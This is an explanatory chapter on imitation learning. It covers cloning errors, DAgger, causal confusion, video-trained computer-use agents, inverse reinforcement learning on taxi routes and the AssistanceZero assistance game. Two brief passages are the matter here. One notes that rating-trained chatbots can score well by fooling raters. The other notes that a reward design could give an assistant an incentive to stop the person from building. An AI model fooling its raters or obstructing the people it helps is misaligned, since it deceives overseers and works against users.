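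More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues recorded a person steering a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space, and trained a simple controller on the recordings. The kart kept falling off when the controller steered, and training on more laps made no difference, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover.

They found the same thing in a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle, because none of its examples showed how to get out.

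### DAgger: asking about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner runs its policy and records every situation it gets into, including those that follow from its mistakes.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
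4. The learner adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The learner repeats steps 2 to 4, and at the end keeps the policy that performs best in a final check.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over the controls part of the time. Otherwise, a poor first policy may spend most of its run in situations that a better policy would never reach.

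In the kart game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the controller no longer fell off the track. In the Mario game, DAgger's player learned to free itself from obstacles and travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

DAgger avoids the quadratic growth because it measures the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, including those that follow a mistake. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the clerk could put any mistake right with three extra steps, u would be 3 and the extra cost in a 50-step task at 1% error would be about 1.5. If a mistake can't be put right, such as a payment to a fraudster, u can be as large as T. The formula then gives 25, the same as the bound for plain cloning.

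DAgger also goes beyond passive watching, because the expert answers questions about situations the learner has produced, much as the clerk answered yes-or-no questions about her cut-off. The expert doesn't have to explain anything, but she does have to look through screens from failed runs and say what she would click on each one. The kart needed about 15,000 labelled images before it stopped falling off the track. Somebody also has to run the half-trained policy, which for payments would require a copy of the system with no real money in it.

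Despite this drawback, DAgger is still used. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method for reducing compounding errors and uses a variant of it.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Some of a cloned policy's mistakes come from relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's braking very well in the recordings. But when the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to learn from the road, and it drives well.

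The clerk's assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose referring an invoice to the manager takes five clicks, and the software turns the invoice amber after the first. A cloned policy might learn to finish referring any amber invoice and to pay all the others. If the clerk pays 380 invoices with three clicks each and refers 20 with five clicks each, this policy predicts 1,220 of her 1,240 clicks correctly, or more than 98%. But it never makes the first click of a referral, so when it works on its own, it pays every invoice.

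This makes accuracy on recorded actions a poor test, even if the recordings are new to the learner. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulation in which one network saw the car's recent path and another didn't. The network that saw the path was better at predicting recordings kept back from training. But when the two networks drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a lot. De Haan and colleagues got a similar result in the video game *Pong*, where adding the player's previous action to the picture made the network better at predicting new recordings but worse at playing.

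*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on this last case, in which a policy learns to repeat the previous action. People usually carry on with what they were doing, so repetition is a good prediction at nearly every moment except when they make a decision. A task's conditions also show up in those decisions, such as the clerk's first click on a referral.

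ALVINN had already had a similar problem. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove back the other way, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. Pomerleau concluded that the network needed more varied situations in training.

This problem is related to that of the two invoice rules, which agree on every case in the record. But the clerk's assistant might wait months for an invoice on which the rules disagree, such as one for $8,000 from an old supplier. With the brake light, the learner's own behaviour breaks the pattern as soon as the learner starts driving.

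If the learner observes n features, any subset of them might be the real causes, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities, or 1,024 for ten features. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any of these subsets. They then looked for situations where the resulting policies disagreed and asked the expert about those. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. Where asking isn't possible, their method can run the policies and see which scores best, but a trace of office work doesn't include a score.

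Researchers have still not found a general solution to causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes it as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Each known case has needed its own fix, unless the researchers could keep asking the expert.

It also mentions that some robots learn from demonstrations that come with written instructions. Researchers have found that changing the instruction often has little effect on what these robots do. One explanation is that the camera supplies far more data than the short instruction, so the instruction has little influence on what the robot learns. If a robot has only ever seen a certain table when the instruction was to clear it, the picture alone is enough to predict the right actions in training, so the robot can learn very little from the instruction even when it is present throughout.

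### When plain copying is enough

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that plain cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. For years, that bound was a standard argument for asking the expert.

They look at the chance that the copy differs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of the error rate per step. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until their first disagreement, the expert and the copy go through the same situations. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's runs or the copy's, and getting lost after a slip can't increase it. Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss makes this chance shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations. The expected shortfall in reward is at most:

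8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward the task can give, |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing between, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a task that either succeeds or fails, so that R is 1, with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5%, the formula gives 0.085. This means the copy succeeds at most 8.5 percentage points less often than the expert. The limit is the same for 50 steps or 500, because the formula doesn't include the number of steps.

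The result requires the learner to use the same rule, or at least the same network, throughout the task, as nearly all practical systems do. The expert's own policy must also be among the candidates the learner can choose from. When both conditions hold and the expert is consistent, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of asking the expert can do better in every case. They also cloned experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the copies did no worse when the tasks were longer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises the theory similarly.

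Office work will often break the second condition. If the clerk rejects an invoice because of a telephone call, no policy based only on her screen can match hers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can build up with length again in such cases. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested this with simulated bodies that had to move for 50 to 450 steps, using a learner that could see only part of the situation. Cloning got much worse as the tasks got longer, and DAgger was less affected. The experiments suggest that cloning gets worse with length mainly because of this mismatch, not because of a shortage of examples.

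Careless experts also make cloning harder. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who sometimes takes a random action, and a learner that should match what the expert would achieve without those slips. Once the expert slips more than roughly once per run, the number of demonstrations plain cloning needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This is roughly because a demonstration continues from wherever a slip led, so few demonstrations show the late steps of a faultless run. If the clerk slipped on 10% of her steps, only about one 50-step demonstration in 194 would be free of slips. If she slipped only once in several hundred steps, this problem wouldn't arise. Asking the same careless expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches avoids the exponential growth.

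How fast errors grow also depends on the type of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary smoothly, as in steering, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. When the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies for the smooth case: committing to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that include deliberate departures from the usual path. The second resembles Pomerleau's use of shifted images.

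In this respect, software is easier than driving, because buttons and keys come from a fixed list. Given enough demonstrations, plain copying could work well if the clerk being copied is careful and bases her decisions only on what is on her screen. But the guarantee is about the average run, so a copy that gets only the electricity bill wrong would still meet it. That bill is one invoice in several hundred, and the guarantee allows many more failures than that.

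### Learning from videos without a record of the clicks

All of these methods need a record of the expert's actions, and most videos of people using computers don't have one. A YouTube tutorial shows menus opening and text appearing, but no file records where the person clicked.

An *inverse dynamics model* fills in the missing actions. It takes the screens before and after a moment and infers what happened in between:

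âₜ = f(oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here oₜ is the screen at time t and âₜ is the inferred action. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) contrasts this with a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action.

Inferring an action afterwards is much easier than predicting it. To predict whether the clerk will pay a $6,000 invoice, a model needs information about her limit. If the next screen shows "payment sent", the model can infer her click once it has learned which button produces that message. An inverse dynamics model can therefore recover every click without learning anything about why the clerk made it.

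OpenAI's Video PreTraining used this method in 2022 for the game Minecraft. An inverse dynamics model added the missing actions to a large collection of unlabelled videos, and behavioural cloning then trained a player on the labelled videos. Two projects from October 2025 applied the idea to *computer-use agents*, AI systems that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained an inverse dynamics model without any human demonstrations. An automated browser visited web pages and clicked, scrolled and typed more or less at random, producing about 600,000 examples of a screen, an action and the screen that followed. On held-out examples, the model identified the whole action from the screens before and after 91.7% of the time, including the position of a click or the text typed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose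 model, did so 70.5% of the time.

Song and colleagues then used the model to label 53,125 YouTube tutorials for 69 applications, which gave one trajectory per video. An earlier project had taken six months and more than $32,000 to collect 22,000 tasks by hand. If the 91.7% accuracy held for the tutorials, only about a third of 12-step trajectories would have every label right. But these errors don't compound as a policy's do, because a wrong label doesn't change what happens next in the video.

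Song and colleagues tested agents on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 desktop computer tasks. Further training on the trajectories labelled from videos raised the score of Qwen 2.5-VL 7B, a small general-purpose model, from 1.9% to 13.0%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which already specialised in computer use, rose from 27.3% to 31.1%. When they had another system label the same videos less accurately, training on those labels lowered UI-TARS's score from 27.3% to 23.8%.

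Larger models received a few relevant trajectories as examples to read before each task. Song and colleagues varied what these examples contained:

| Success on OSWorld-Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Screens only | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Screens and actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Screens, actions and written reasoning | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

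Screens alone did not help. Adding the actions helped a little, but more than half of the total gain for each of the three models came from the written reasoning, which Gemini had produced afterward to explain each step. One percentage point is fewer than four tasks, so the individual differences are weak evidence, but the order is the same for all three.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained its inverse dynamics model on 154 hours of screen video with a log of people's real clicks and keystrokes. The model first identifies when an action happened and its type, then works out details such as where a click landed. It found about 70% of the actions in held-out videos, but only 8% of key presses other than ordinary typing, because pressing a key often changes very little on the screen. Song and colleagues' model doesn't handle keyboard shortcuts at all. The old programs that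 couldn't record a user's clicks also missed some actions, and recording only the screen doesn't eliminate this problem.

Lu and colleagues checked 500 inferred actions from new tutorials by hand and found that 66% were right. They still got useful training data from 39,000 videos, with 1.52 million steps in total. Qwen 2.5-VL 7B solved 9.3% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks when trained only on clean, human-recorded demonstrations, and 15.8% when trained on the videos first and then on the demonstrations. Finishing with clean demonstrations may explain why so many wrong labels did no obvious harm.

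When Lu and colleagues raised the limit from 20 steps per task to 50, the agent with the extra video training improved from 14.1% to 15.8%, while the agent without it did no better. They think the long videos, which averaged 39 steps, taught the agent to keep going after a mistake. If so, the training partly addresses compounding errors, although a gain of 1.7 points is only about six tasks.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current agents use computers. They are better evidence of how much videos help, which may be less for stronger models. Among the three large models, the gain fell from 3.0 points for the weakest to 1.6 for the strongest. But Jedi, a system that combined o3 with a model for locating items on the screen, started at 50.6%, higher than any of the three, and still gained 2.2 points.

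### What a tutorial doesn't show

The people in these videos were teaching a task rather than just doing their work, and tutorials are usually narrated. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a transcript of what the person said in the minute before and after each action, so that it could write a short reason for the step. Their system therefore had much of the explanation that a silent trace lacks.

Both projects mainly taught agents to operate software. In *Watch and Learn*, the gains were largest for the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the media player VLC, which have plenty of step-by-step tutorials. They were smaller for the email program Thunderbird and the LibreOffice programs, for which good tutorials are scarce. Examples from randomly chosen videos didn't help o3, which seems to have needed a video about the specific task, showing which menu to open and which box to fill in.

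The agent's goal came from the user's instructions. In one OSWorld task, the user says that the volume in VLC is 125% and asks the agent to increase it to 200%. A video can show where the setting is, but the user has to say how loud she wants it. Similarly, a tutorial for the clerk's accounting software could show how to pay an invoice and how to refer one to a manager, but not that her company's limit is $5,000.

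Combining videos from many companies doesn't solve this. Suppose half the videos come from firms that refer invoices above $5,000, half come from firms that refer invoices above $10,000, and nothing on the screen identifies the firm. For a $7,000 invoice, the policy minimizes its logarithmic loss by giving a 50% probability to referring it. More videos would only make that 50% more precise, but the clerk refers every $7,000 invoice she gets. The assistant can learn her limit only from records of her own firm's work, such as the recordings some companies now make of their employees, or from somebody who tells it.

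## Inferring goals from taxi routes and building in Minecraft

An assistant that copies a taxi driver's turns can help only on trips like those it has recorded. If it could work out how she weighs factors such as time and tolls, it could plan a route to an address she has never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is meant to infer those priorities from her driving. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied IRL to 100,000 miles of taxi journeys around Pittsburgh.

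Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that earns the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) did the reverse, starting from the behaviour of someone who acts optimally and searching for the reward function. Many reward functions always fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every route, for example, makes every route optimal, so it fits anything the driver does. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell preferred a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

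### Matching the expert's averages

People often know what matters in a task without knowing how much each thing matters. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from pedestrians and doesn't change lanes too often. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but didn't believe they could put an exact weight on each of these considerations. In their method, a person lists the considerations and the system infers the weights by watching someone do the task.

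Each consideration is a *feature*, a number that describes a state, such as 1 if the car has just hit something and 0 if it hasn't. If f(ζ) is the list of feature totals over a whole trajectory ζ, and θ is the list of weights, then:

reward(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) = θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …

Suppose an expert averages six miles of motorway and three left turns per trip, and these are the only features. Any other driver with the same averages earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. If two drivers' vectors of averages are a distance ε apart and the weight vector has length at most 1, their average rewards differ by at most ε. A learner can therefore do as well as the expert without finding the expert's weights.

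Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a learner in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and work out its average feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negligible.

At the end, a person can pick a policy from the collection, or the learner can randomly pick one of several at the start of each run.

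They tested this in a motorway simulation, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, he avoided other cars and preferred the right-hand lane, where he spent 59.8% of the time and the learned driver spent 60.4%. In the "nasty" style, he hit as many cars as he could, and the learned driver did the same. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one, so the weights also fit the driving styles here, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

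A second test compared the method with copying. Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 regions, a few of them with rewards, and an expert moved around it. One learner repeated the expert's move in every square it had seen her visit and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than the learner that inferred rewards. The copier had to learn a move for each of 16,384 squares, while the other learner needed only 64 numbers, one for each region. The second learner also had an advantage, because Abbeel and Ng told it where the regions were and gave it a full description of how moves worked on the grid.

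### The model that assumes least

Matching averages isn't enough to predict a route. If the expert averages six miles of motorway per trip, a learner could match that by driving twelve miles of motorway on half of its trips and none on the rest. Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose a probability distribution over routes. Of the distributions that match the observed averages, they took the one with the highest entropy, the measure of uncertainty that CAP's decision trees used. Any other distribution would favour some routes over others for reasons that aren't based on the features.

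The calculation maximises

H = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to two conditions. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the expected feature counts, Σ P(ζ) f(ζ), must equal the observed average f̃. The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each condition, θ for the feature counts and λ for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0

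Solving for P(ζ) gives:

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers θ are the reward weights. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. A driver who follows this model usually takes good routes and occasionally takes poor ones, so a few odd journeys in the data don't rule out an otherwise sensible set of weights.

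It remains to find θ. The log-probability of an observed route is θ · f(ζ) − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to θ is the model's expected feature counts. Averaged over all the observed routes, the slope is therefore f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ), the observed counts minus the expected ones. This gives the update

θ ← θ + α × (observed counts − expected counts)

where α sets the size of the step. If real drivers use more motorway than the model expects, the weight on motorway goes up. When the counts match, the updates stop. On a road map there is only one highest point to climb to, so the starting weights don't affect the answer.

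### What two toll roads reveal about a driver

Suppose a driver passes two toll roads, each with a free alternative. The first saves 10 minutes for $3, and she takes it 80% of the time. The second saves 5 minutes for $3, and she takes it 50% of the time. The features are minutes saved (weight θ₁) and dollars paid (weight θ₂). Both features are zero for the free roads.

In the maximum-entropy model, the odds of taking a toll road are exp(θ₁ × minutes + θ₂ × dollars). Odds of 80 to 20 are 4, and odds of 50 to 50 are 1. Taking logarithms gives two equations:

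10θ₁ + 3θ₂ = log 4 = 1.386

5θ₁ + 3θ₂ = log 1 = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 5θ₁ = 1.386, so θ₁ = 0.277. The second equation then gives θ₂ = −0.462. Each minute saved adds 0.277 units of reward and each dollar spent subtracts 0.462, so the driver values her time at 0.277/0.462, or $0.60 a minute.

We can infer the driver's priorities only because she faced two different trade-offs between time and money. The first equation alone fits any value of time above $0.30 a minute, and even a driver who doesn't care about money at all (θ₁ = 0.139, θ₂ = 0). The second alone fits $0.60 a minute, but it equally fits a driver who ignores both time and money and tosses a coin. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a more general result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*: under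 a model of this kind, watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines her rewards up to a constant.

The update rule reaches the same weights less directly. If both weights start at zero, the model gives each road a 50% chance of being taken. Suppose she also makes equally many trips past each one. On trips past the first toll road, she saves an average of 8 minutes and pays an average of $2.40, while the model predicts 5 minutes and $1.50. On trips past the second, her averages match the model's. Both weights therefore go up, and for a while the weight on dollars is positive, as if she liked paying tolls. But the model then predicts that she will take the second toll road more than half the time, and later updates push the weight on dollars below zero.

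### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues represented the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments with 900,000 possible moves between them, which makes too many routes to list. Their algorithm first works backwards from the destination, adding up the weight of all the routes that lead there from each segment, to find the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the starting point to calculate how often a driver would be expected to use each segment, and multiplies that number by the segment's features to get the expected feature counts. To save time, they considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes for each trip.

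The data came from GPS units in the cabs of 25 drivers over 12 weeks, about 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers were doing their jobs, so the recordings were traces rather than teaching demonstrations. The researchers matched the GPS points to roads and split the record wherever a cab stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or circular. They trained the model on a fifth of the rest, roughly 1,850 trips, and tested it on the other 7,403.

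They described each route with 22 numbers. These gave the miles driven by road type, by speed range and by number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The model learned one set of weights for all the drivers and a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads.

For each test trip, the researchers gave the model the start and the destination and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took:

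| Method | Distance in common with the real route | Trips with at least 90% in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choices (better version) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin method builds on Ng and Russell's rule of thumb. It has trouble when no single set of weights makes the driver's route clearly better than every other, which is common with real people. The turn-by-turn method gives each turn a probability based on the best route that follows it, so equally good routes can get different probabilities. For example, if three routes to the same place are equally good and two of them share their first street, the driver has two equally good options at the first junction. The method therefore gives the route on its own street 50% and the other two 25% each, while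 maximum entropy gives each route a third.

Predicting that drivers take the fastest route would have got 72% of the distance right without watching any of them. Watching them added a modest improvement of about six percentage points. The route the best model predicted still differed substantially from the driver's on nearly half of the trips, though no single prediction could always match a driver who alternates between two roads she likes equally.

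Google has since used the method on a far larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide. According to Rawat and Rust, this model learned 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, whereas Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features and fewer than 2,000 training trips.

### Guessing the destination

So far the model has needed to be told where the driver is going. But the same weights can help to infer the destination while she is still on the way. Bayes' theorem gives:

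P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(route so far | destination) × P(destination)

Suppose that, before she turns, the toll-road driver is equally likely to be going to the station or the airport. She then turns onto a street that every route to the station uses. Two routes lead to the airport, and the one along this street takes ten minutes longer. The extra ten minutes reduce her reward by 2.77 units, which makes the slow route one-sixteenth as likely as the fast one, so she would take it on one airport trip in 17. The odds are now 17 to 1 that she is going to the station, a probability of about 94%. If she went to the airport 17 times as often as to the station, the two destinations would be equally likely after this turn.

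In their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues used the taxi data to predict the next turn, the rest of the route and the destination. They suggested that a car could use such predictions to help a driver who hadn't said where she was going, by warning her about traffic ahead or turning on the heating at home before she arrived.

### Sharing a goal that only one player can see

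An assistant that helps while still guessing the user's goal has a harder problem than a route predictor, because its actions change what happens next. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem as an *assistance game*. Fern and colleagues had earlier called such problems hidden-goal decision processes, and Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan (2016) called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

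The game has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. At each step t, the person takes an action aᴴ, the assistant takes an action aᴿ, and both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here θ stands for whatever the person wants, which could be a set of weights or the blueprint of a house. Only the person can see θ. The assistant has to choose its actions from the history of what both players have done, and it aims to maximise their expected total reward:

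J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

These rules give an assistant several reasons to behave helpfully. It gains from finding out what the person wants before it does anything hard to undo. It has no reason to do what the person is about to do anyway, since they share one score and can get more done by dividing the work. And it gains nothing from merely looking helpful, because the score in an assistance game depends on the person's real goal. Developers train most chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot can score well by fooling the raters.

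Until recently, researchers had solved these games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, each location can hold one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An action earns +1 if it brings the building one step closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it one step further away.

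### How AssistanceZero decides where to put a block

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, and its own contribution to the shared score was hard to isolate. Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks helped a little, but the researchers point out that this could be dangerous, because it gives the assistant an incentive to stop the person from building. Their best version of PPO built only 7% of the house.

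AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it has the rules of the game. In an assistance game, the results of a move also depend on what the person does next and on a goal the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. It works like this:

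1. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four things: promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of the total reward still to come, the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, and the probability of each action the person might take next.
2. A search tries out sequences of moves in simulation. It picks actions for the assistant, draws the person's actions from the network's predictions, and scores the results by averaging over the possible houses.
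3. The assistant chooses mainly among the actions that the search explored most.
4. After many games with a simulated person, the training program compares the network's guesses with what happened, including the real blueprint, and adjusts the network. The process then starts again.

Suppose the network gives a location a 70% chance of being stone in the finished house, a 20% chance of being glass and a 10% chance of being empty. Placing stone there has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so it is worthwhile. If stone had only a 45% chance, the expected score would be −0.1, and the assistant should work elsewhere until the person's actions gave it more evidence. Some jobs need little evidence. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the windows.

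The assistant's most striking behaviour was its response to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. An assistant that copied actions would have had only an example of breaking one block, but AssistanceZero could treat the correction as evidence about the height of the whole wall, presumably because walls in its training houses tended to be level. This depends on remembering the game so far. When the researchers removed the network's memory, the assistant no longer contributed anything to the house.

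### Better than copying a helper

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two that learned by imitation. The first used the method behind autocomplete. It learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions, with the blueprints removed, to predict the builder's next action, and acted only when it was confident. The second started from the first and then learned to copy an experienced Minecraft player who had helped people build houses without seeing the blueprint. All three assistants then worked with the same simulated builder on new houses:

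| | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copying a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero cut the builder's work by 27%, and the imitators cut it by about 2%. This doesn't show that imitation must fail at this task, because the imitators had recordings of the human helper from only nine sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers allowed. More recordings might have helped the imitators. But recordings of good helpers are scarce in most kinds of work, so an assistant that needs fewer of them has a practical advantage.

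In a small study, sixteen people then worked with the assistants in Minecraft. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied from person to person. They rated each helper's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without being told which helper was which. The average ratings were 1.7 for the copying assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections.

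### Why a goal can survive a change of circumstances

When a bridge closes, the best turn may change at junctions several miles away. A policy cloned from taxi drivers was trained on no examples of driving without that bridge. Ziebart and colleagues note that a model of drivers' local habits would need a separate set of habits for every destination and every such circumstance, with very little data for each. If the assistant has instead learned the drivers' weights, it can remove the bridge from the map and calculate new routes, because the drivers still dislike slow roads and hard left turns as much as before.

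The advantage comes from planning ahead, so it disappears in tasks that take only one step. The toll-road driver makes a single choice, and behavioural cloning with minutes and dollars as its inputs could learn the same two weights. Both methods would then predict that she takes the first toll road half the time if the price rises to $6, and 20% of the time if it rises to $9.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a more drastic change. Fu and colleagues used demonstrations to train simulated four-legged "ants" to walk, then disabled two of the legs. The ant trained by imitation failed completely because the movements it had learned needed all four legs. An ant trained with a reward function inferred from the same kind of data learned to crawl.

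Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has changed so little that past behaviour doesn't show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want from a car and used the estimates to simulate a tax Denmark had never had. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most people better off and reduce pollution.

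All of this requires the right reward function, and one that fits the behaviour perfectly may still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the simple example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. This reward reproduces her behaviour exactly, but it only restates her habits. For the first toll road, it would amount to "she likes this road", and it would still predict 80% after the toll had tripled. Such a reward is good enough for comparing policies while the environment stays the same, but it can give the wrong answer once the environment changes.

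### What the researchers supplied

Neither system worked out a goal from actions alone. Their designers had already decided what kinds of goal were possible, how the world worked and how people tend to act:

| | Taxi routes | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Any weighting of 22 road features | Any arrangement of blocks, with a collection of houses to learn from |
| The world | A map of the road network | A simulator of the building game |
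| The person | Better routes are exponentially more likely | A model based on recordings of people building |
| Left to infer | The weights | The block at each location |

The list of features matters most when it leaves something out. Suppose the model of the toll-road driver included minutes but not tolls. The best fit would be a weight of about 0.10 on each minute saved. The model would predict that she takes the two toll roads 74% and 63% of the time, instead of 80% and 50%, and that raising the tolls would make no difference. Ziebart and colleagues' list didn't include the weather or the time of day, though they planned to add such features. Their model therefore couldn't learn that drivers avoid a steep road in winter or a busy one at rush hour.

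Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose the model of the person just as carefully, and they tried eight simulated builders. Those that only maximised reward built faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. The assistants trained with them performed worst. Builders cloned from 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated. After 20 minutes they had finished at most 71% of the house, while real people had finished 95%. The best results came from combining the two approaches in a search that looks for rewarding actions but stays close to what the cloned builder would do. The combined builder finished 91% of the house.

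The people in the Minecraft study also had a precise goal, because the game showed it to them as a see-through house. Most requests to an assistant are vaguer. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train chatbots on an assistance game whose possible goals are a large collection of tasks described in ordinary language. One language model would play a user with a particular task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant wouldn't see the task description, so it would have a reason to ask the user about the task.

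## Telling a person's preferences from their mistakes

The maximum-entropy model treats a taxi driver's bad route as a random slip, but many human mistakes aren't random. Suppose a user's expense reports are due on the 5th of each month, and for a year he has filed each one about a week late. He may prefer to spend the start of the month on other work. He may want to file on time but keep putting it off. Or he may believe the deadline is the 15th and think he has been early every time.

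A good assistant would respond differently in each case. If he prefers other work, it should probably stop reminding him. If he procrastinates, it could fill in the form so that he only has to sign it. If he has the date wrong, it only needs to tell him the right one. But the record is the same in all three cases, so the assistant can't tell which explanation is right from more late reports, just as more invoices couldn't distinguish between the clerk's two rules.

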